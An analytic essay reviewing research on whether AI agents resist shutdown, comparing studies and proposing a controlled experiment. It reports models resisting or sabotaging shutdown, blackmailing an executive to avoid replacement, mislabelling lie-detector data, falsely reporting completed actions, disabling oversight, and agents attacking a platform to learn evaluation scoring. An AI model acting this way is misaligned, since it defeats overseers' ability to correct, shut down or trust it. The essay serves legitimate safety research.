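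Results varied far more between models than between scoring rules. Gemini 4 Argon showed self-preservation in 4 percent of episodes, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 61 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 64 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted covertly in 55 percent of its cases and directly interfered in 46 percent. Claude Haiku 5.5 mostly stalled, and in 43 percent of its cases it handed the decision back to the human. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the human had already delegated the decision, but they admit that it can be reasonable. Many people would want an AI system to ask before deciding its own future, so Claude Haiku 5.5's 61 percent is less worrying than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 64 percent.

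Resistance also varied across the nine types of decision. Agents resisted most often when they had to give up access or computing power, doing so in 69 percent of those episodes. Accepting shutdown, the subject of most theorems and thought experiments, ranked near the middle for resistance.

Of the eight pressures, what the agent stood to lose had the largest effect. In the hand-written scenarios with every pressure at full strength, agents blocked the step in 24 percent of episodes. Replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode lowered this to 12 percent. The effect varied widely between models, with Claude Haiku 5.5 dropping by 39 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changing. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had found that telling agents they would be terminated made no clear difference to how often they took the shortcut. The two results don't really conflict, since the models were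 different and the rates were so low to begin with.

Instrumental convergence would predict the effect of lower stakes, because an agent in a restricted mode can still do something for its goal. But a model that had picked up a fear of death from human writing would behave in the same way. Zhang and colleagues tried to find out what agents were protecting by keeping the decision the same and changing who would pay for it:

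| Decision | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a knowledge test honestly | A high score means the agent's deletion: 24% cheat | The score changes nothing: 5% |
| Label transcripts to train a lie detector | It will monitor the agent: 21% mislabel | It will monitor another agent or a person: 7% |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | The memory has a clinic's only notes: 54% resist | It has no such notes: 10% |
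| Apply a rule for cutting costs | The rule removes an ordinary tool: 64% bend it | The rule removes the agent: 51% |

In the first two rows, agents seem to be acting for themselves. In the third, they are mostly protecting other people's records, though telling the human about the notes would have been enough. The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that agents protect themselves more than they protect other software. A single rate of self-preservation combines all of these cases.

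Agents' words matched their actions in only 43 percent of the 1,831 episodes with self-preservation. In 35 percent, the agent promised to act but never did, and in another 9 percent it claimed to have done something it hadn't. In the remaining 13 percent, it called the right tool but altered what it submitted, for example by leaving the damaging part out of a report. A reviewer would have to check the tool calls to find the broken promises and read what the agent submitted to find the altered reports. When agents had to evaluate themselves, checks based on tool use caught only about a quarter of the cases.

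A broken promise isn't always evidence of self-preservation, since some agents ended the conversation early, apparently because they weren't capable enough to finish. When the shutdown or restriction was already scheduled and would go ahead unless the agent interfered, agents showed self-preservation slightly more often than when the agent had to carry out the step itself (35 percent against 30), but they blocked the step less often (16 percent against 24). Cancelling a scheduled shutdown requires more of an agent than failing to carry one out, so it is stronger evidence of goal pursuit.

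Of the five tests, SurvAIval gives the best evidence for something like the strong version of the claim about shutdown, because it uses recent models, tools and a wide range of situations. But its results still fall well short of supporting that version. Zhang and colleagues wrote the scenarios to elicit self-preservation, so the 26.4 percent rate doesn't predict how often it will happen in ordinary use. Even so, agents carried out the step without protest in nearly three quarters of episodes. None of the scenarios tests whether an agent would take permanent control away from people, which catastrophic goal pursuit requires.

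### Sampling goals

The instrumental convergence thesis is about a wide range of final goals, and none of these experiments samples final goals widely. Biyani and colleagues used 150 tasks or recorded sessions, all of them software work. The role-reversal test's 1,000 scenarios are all versions of one decision. SurvAIval has more variety, but its scenarios were chosen because they put the agent's continued operation in conflict with what somebody needs.

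A test of convergence would sample many goals, because running one goal a thousand times would give a precise answer about that goal but almost no information about others. Researchers could write a long list of goals before seeing any results, including goals that are nearly finished, goals that a successor could take over, and goals that have nothing to do with computers. They could then draw 40 at random and give each to the same agent, keeping the shutdown and the way to resist it the same. Each goal would need a control in which shutdown doesn't interfere with the goal. If, for 30 of the 40 goals, the agent usually resisted shutdown but didn't in the controls, researchers could be fairly confident that it would do the same for roughly 60 to 86 percent of the goals on the list.

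This would still test only goals that people assign in a prompt. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent might resist shutdown more strongly for an unwanted goal it acquired in training. They suggest running their test on models deliberately trained to be misaligned. That would show how such a goal affects an agent's response to shutdown, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

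## Ruling out other explanations of the observed behaviour

An agent that avoids shutdown in a test may be reasoning like the chess robot, which stays on because it has games left to play. But other causes could produce the same behaviour. Four explanations come up most often, and they predict different things:

- *Staying on serves a goal.* The agent has unfinished work and can't do it when it is off. It should therefore stop resisting once the work is done, or once somebody else is going to do it. This is the explanation that instrumental convergence offers.
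- *Its instructions conflict.* Somebody told the agent to finish a task and also to accept shutdown, without making clear which comes first. A clear order of priority should end the resistance, and agents should be just as erratic when harmless instructions conflict.
- *It imitates.* Language models learn from text in which people fear death and fictional machines turn on their operators. A model that copies these patterns might resist even when staying on achieves nothing, and might resist more when the situation resembles a story.
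- *It reacts to a test.* The agent takes the situation for an exercise and does what it thinks the exercise requires. Its behaviour should change once it is convinced that the situation is real, though it could change in either direction.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. An agent could also value survival for its own sake, but a language model would probably have learned that tendency from human text, so this explanation predicts much the same behaviour as imitation.

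### The dispute over shutdown resistance

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran one of the best-known tests, which Thorstad describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and, partway through, warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

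Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. When they added that Grok 4 should comply even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted 67 percent of the time. When they said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, the rate fell to 2 percent.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) gives a much higher figure for Grok 4, about 90 percent despite a strong instruction. The placement of the instruction may explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues mention that it affected how often models sabotaged the shutdown in this study.

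Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, built a similar test in 2025 and read what Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its thinking. They ran each version 1,000 times:

| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it should allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown comes before everything else, and this is how to do it | 100% |
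| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it has been wiped | 100% |
| To shut down, but only after it had finished the task | 100% |

The 7 percent can't be compared with Schlatter and colleagues' figures, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early. The last three rows are more informative, because a thousand compliant episodes out of a thousand put the true failure rate under those conditions below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in these three versions, over 500 episodes each.

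Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models had resisted shutdown because it was unclear which instruction took priority. Some of the resistance also looks like a reaction to being tested. In a third of the episodes where Gemini failed to comply at once, its output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The share was 89 percent among the smaller number of failures that occurred after a warning.

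These results are strong evidence against a powerful survival drive in the three models. A model with such a drive should have resisted when it learned that it would be wiped, and tried to avoid shutdown even after finishing its work. The results also count against imitation as an explanation, for the same reasons.

These results are much weaker evidence against the goal explanation. An instruction to put shutdown first works like the chess robot's penalty for obstructing its operators. The reason to stay on remains, but the instruction outweighs it. Schlatter and colleagues don't claim a survival drive either. The title of their paper, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, attributes the resistance to unfinished tasks, and a model that resists shutdown to finish its task is doing what Omohundro described. The two groups therefore disagree less than it seems.

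The reanalysis also has gaps. Its clearest instructions changed both the order of priority and the explanation of how to comply. Gemini had sometimes done nothing because it treated inaction as the way to accept shutdown, so part of the improvement came from clearing up a practical misunderstanding. Grok 4, which had resisted shutdown the most, was not among the three models in the reanalysis.

Thorstad gives four reasons for not drawing strong conclusions about catastrophe from Schlatter and colleagues' work. The task involved no significant harm, the evidence came from one study of one task, resistance to shutdown was largely confined to one model out of 13, and clearer instructions eliminated it in other models. The third reason is fair only for models that had been told to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, the three most capable models all resisted nearly every time.

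Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues varied ambiguity separately from the need for a shortcut, which helps show how much ambiguity explains. Making the rule against the shortcut vague raised the number of shortcuts taken from 4 to 14 in 210 runs. When the rule was clear but the official route was blocked, the number was 37. Ambiguity therefore has an effect, but a smaller one than needing the shortcut.

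Most of the agents that took shortcuts had seen the rules. A review of the transcripts confirmed 83 cases of shortcuts. In 69 of them the agent had opened a document stating the relevant limits, and in 74 it had tried the official route first. Reminders still reduced the behaviour in a small follow-up with two Gemini models and a blocked route, where agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs without a reminder of the policy and in 4 of 18 with one.

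People who accept all this still disagree about how reassuring it is. Some think that forbidding harmful actions one at a time will fail as agents get better at finding new ones, because developers can't list every harmful action that would help an agent with its task. Others think that if an agent reliably obeys clearly stated priorities, people can choose those priorities and remove much of the danger. The second view seems reasonable for goals that an agent gets from its instructions. It is less reassuring for goals that an agent acquires in training, because the instruction to accept shutdown could then conflict with a goal that nobody stated.

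### Whether the model thinks the situation is real

In a 2025 study published by Anthropic, Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies in a simulated office. Each model handled a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was going to shut the model down that afternoon. Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown.

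Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the samples in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was an evaluation. This suggests that the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. If so, tests understate how often it would misbehave in real use, and more obvious tests understate this more.

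But Lynch and colleagues grouped the samples by what the model wrote, rather than controlling which group each sample fell into. A model already inclined to refuse may produce reasons to doubt the story, and one already planning blackmail has to treat the executive as real for the plan to make sense. In that case the statement would result from the decision rather than cause it. Testing this requires changing what the model believes while holding everything else fixed.

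Zhang and colleagues tried something close to this by telling agents that they were in an evaluation, which lowered the rate of self-preservation only from 68 to 60 percent. Two of the models whose thinking they could read, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, called at least 95 percent of episodes a test, yet showed self-preservation in 29 and 48 percent of them. For these models, at least, suspecting a test doesn't prevent the behaviour. The comparison is still imperfect because an agent may not believe what it is told about being tested.

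Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues avoided much of the problem by making their tasks look like ordinary office work. They found only 11 transcripts out of 1,680 in which an agent clearly suspected a test, and the agent took no shortcut in ten of those. However, an agent can suspect a test without writing that down.

Lynch and colleagues also tested a version with no goal conflict, in which the model had no assigned goal and its successor had exactly the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others questioned the description of the successor or assumed that replacing them must be bad for the company.

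The goal explanation does not easily account for this, since an agent that only wants the work done has little reason to stop an equally good replacement. Conflicting instructions do not easily account for it either, because there was no task for the shutdown to interrupt. Imitation fits better, because an affair that comes to light on the day of the shutdown is the kind of detail a novelist plants for a character to use, and a model trained on novels might well use it. But an agent that doubts the replacement's quality could still be serving a goal, and Lynch and colleagues thought the behaviour had several causes.

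### Threats of deletion

If agents care about their own survival, a threat of permanent deletion should make them resist more. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether it does.

Mia Hopman and colleagues studied scheming, meaning here covertly pursuing a goal that the agent's operators don't share. They found little scheming under realistic conditions, and the rates were very sensitive to added text that encouraged the agent to act independently. According to Zhang and colleagues, Hopman's group also found that a threat of deletion increased scheming in Gemini 3 Pro, and that removing the threat nearly eliminated it. This result comes from one model with one modified system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives before it starts work).

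Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no such effect. When they told agents that permanent termination was at stake, the number of shortcuts went from 4 in 210 runs to 3 in 210. The true rate could still be as high as about 4 percent, so the experiment rules out a large increase on these tasks but could have missed a doubling.

The two studies also measured different things. Many of the shortcuts were ways of getting a job done, such as moving credits between teams, and an agent trying to avoid deletion might not see how they would help. Hopman and colleagues looked for covert behaviour in pursuit of a hidden aim. One study used a prompt that made scheming more likely, while the other tried to avoid nudging its agents. A threat of deletion may matter mainly when an agent is already inclined to resist for some other reason. In Schlatter and colleagues' study, telling a model that it would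 never run again modestly increased sabotage, but only in models that were already sabotaging.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that there are two kinds of resistance. Among the episodes with self-preservation, agents cited their own fate in 37 percent, the task in 30 percent and other people in 19 percent. Each kind responded to different changes in the 12 hand-written scenarios:

| Change | Episodes where the agent resists and cites its own fate | Episodes where it resists and cites the task |
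|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 12% |
| The agent faces a restricted mode instead of deletion | 3% | 12% |
| The work will get done without the agent | 10% | About 6% |

The last row is some of the best evidence for the goal explanation, because that test changed how useful the agent's survival was while keeping the threat the same. When a rehearsed manual routine could do the work, agents cited the task about half as often.

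The middle row fits both the goal explanation and imitation. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b mentioned its own survival in 45 to 67 percent of episodes under most conditions, but in 4 percent when only a restricted mode was at stake. This makes it less likely that the model produced the reason afterwards for the human's benefit, but it doesn't explain why survival mattered in the model's reasoning.

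### Evidence for imitation

Agents sometimes protect other AI systems as well as themselves. University of California researchers call this behaviour peer preservation (Fortune, 2026). They suggest that models may be copying patterns in human data, since people protect loved ones and even strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Such protection would be hard to derive from the chess robot's reasoning, unless the other system was helping the agent with its goal.

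In the role-swapping test, models tended to argue for whichever system they were told they were, which is also consistent with imitation. Migliarini and colleagues found that this bias persisted even when keeping the old system was an explicit security risk. A model aiming to help the company would have changed its advice, but one playing a loyal incumbent might not have.

Training results also provide some evidence. Chin reports that Anthropic trained Claude on AI safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI, and that its blackmail rate in one test fell from 65 to 19 percent. More recent Claude models have a blackmail rate at or near zero on the original test. If the stories improved Claude's behaviour, stories about badly behaved AI may have contributed to the blackmail.

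That inference is weaker than it looks, because the training combined stories with principles, and because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause, as painkillers do for headaches. A cleaner test would train three copies of the same model on equal amounts of text. The first copy would get stories in which machines resist shutdown, the second stories in which they accept it, and the third stories that don't mention machines. If the copies differed in how often they resisted shutdown even when staying on achieved nothing, that would be good evidence for imitation.

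Training may also have encouraged resistance by teaching models to work around obstacles. Chin reports that researchers at Palisade Research, the group behind the shutdown study, suggest models learn to do this because training on mathematics and programming rewards them for correct answers. Such a model might treat a shutdown notice as one more obstacle. It would then behave much as the goal explanation predicts, but it could be acting out of habit, and it might keep resisting even when finishing the task was plainly pointless.

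### A lesson from research on apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Stories like this convinced many people that apes could form sentences. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it, and that Nim mostly produced strings of signs until he got what he wanted.

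Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that many claims in the research on scheming rest on anecdotes, that studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions, that it is unclear what theory the studies are testing, and that researchers describe the results in exaggerated terms. They don't deny that AI systems might scheme, and they say the seriousness of the risk is a reason to use better methods.

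Their most useful example is a model that is instructed to recommend dessert A and then learns that dessert B is better. Nobody would worry if it wavered between the two. They regard this as formally equivalent to many findings in which a model is instructed both to finish a task and to shut down. The shutdown scenario makes those findings alarming, but a study without a harmless version of the same conflict can't show whether shutdown has anything to do with the result.

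Confusion may be a good explanation of why an agent stays on when told to shut down, but the agent stays on whatever the cause. The cause still matters for choosing a remedy, because a better instruction would fix confusion but not a goal that outweighs instructions.

Strongly worded prompts cause a similar problem. In one study that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, the prompt told the model that it should achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. Chin reports that in tests by Apollo Research, OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its oversight about 5 percent of the time when given a strong instruction of this kind, and less than 1 percent of the time without one. Most of that behaviour therefore depended on the instruction, but a little occurred without it.

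Summerfield and colleagues also compare a language model to an actor. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly may be gentle at home, so we can infer little about the actor's own behaviour from the performance. A defender of the research can answer that most users meet a model in one role, the helpful assistant, and that if this character resists shutdown, it hardly matters whether there is a different actor underneath. That seems right for practical purposes, but it is still unclear whether a scenario with a secret affair and a deadline brings out that character or another one.

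The 2026 studies by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues each compared matched versions of the same situation, so the complaint about missing controls applies less to them.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A test with many randomly drawn final goals could also separate the four explanations. Researchers could give each of 290 goals to the same agent once in each of six conditions. In five, the agent learns while working that its operators are about to shut it down, and it could prevent this with little effort. Researchers then apply a fixed rule to the tool log to determine whether it did. In the sixth condition, there is no shutdown, and they use the rule to determine whether the agent ignored a harmless change to its instructions.

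| Condition | Serves a goal | Instructions conflict | Imitation | Reaction to a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The work stops if the agent stops, and nobody has said which comes first | High | High | High | High |
| 2. As 1, but another system will finish the work equally well | Near zero | Lower, if the agent sees that it can satisfy both instructions | High | High |
| 3. As 1, but shutdown clearly comes first | Lower, by an amount that depends on how much the goal matters | Near zero | Above zero | Lower, since the exercise is now clear |
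| 4. As 2, but shutdown means permanent deletion | Near zero | Same as 2 | Higher than 2 | Depends on how staged it seems |
| 5. As 1, but the agent has good evidence that the situation is real | Same as 1 | Same as 1 | Same as 1 | Large change in either direction |
| 6. A late notice contradicts the original instructions about the layout of the work | Rarely ignores it | Ignores it about as often as it resists in 1 | Rarely ignores it | Rarely ignores it |

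The researchers should define "near zero", "higher" and "lower" before they collect any data. For example, "near zero" could mean less than 5 percent, and "higher" or "lower" could require a difference of at least ten percentage points. They should also choose goals that don't depend on the layout of the work, or the sixth condition would interfere with the goal as well.

A difference between 20 and 30 percent would be worth detecting. For an 80 percent chance of finding it at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of episodes in each condition is

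(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

Six conditions therefore need about 1,740 episodes for one model. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran slightly fewer for all ten of their models combined, so the experiment is large but feasible.

Using 290 different goals is better than running 40 goals about seven times each, because an agent tends to behave similarly whenever it gets the same goal, so repeated runs add less information. If the correlation between runs of the same goal were 0.1, 290 episodes from 40 goals would provide only about as much information as 180 independent episodes. Rare behaviour also requires more episodes, with about 585 in each condition needed to distinguish a rate of 2 percent from one of 5 percent.

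The first two explanations are the hardest to separate, because an agent that gets its goal from a prompt always has an instruction that shutdown could contradict. Conditions 3 and 6 help to separate them. If agents follow the notice about layout but still resist shutdown when it clearly comes first, conflicting instructions can't fully explain the resistance. If resistance disappears in condition 3, the goal explanation could still be true of agents whose instructions don't mention shutdown or are unclear about it, but it would give much less reason to worry about agents whose instructions are clear.

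A better way to separate the two explanations would be to train some copies of the agent to pursue a goal and then leave the goal out of the prompt. Nobody would have told these agents to finish anything, so their instructions couldn't conflict. If they still resisted shutdown when it would stop the work, but accepted it when another system would finish the work, that would support the goal explanation, and conflicting instructions couldn't account for it.

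### The July 2026 incident

Real incidents are harder to interpret than experiments, but nobody designs them to produce a particular result. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while working on a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers, and that some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

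Information about the scoring was useful to agents with many different tasks, so they appear to have pursued an instrumental goal outside any scenario written to elicit it. The agents were trying to pass an evaluation, not to stay switched on, so their behaviour is not evidence of self-preservation. Some were also willing to sacrifice their own results, which is hard to reconcile with an agent putting itself first. METR, which evaluates AI systems, inferred the motive largely from the agents' written reasoning. There was so much of this reasoning that METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.
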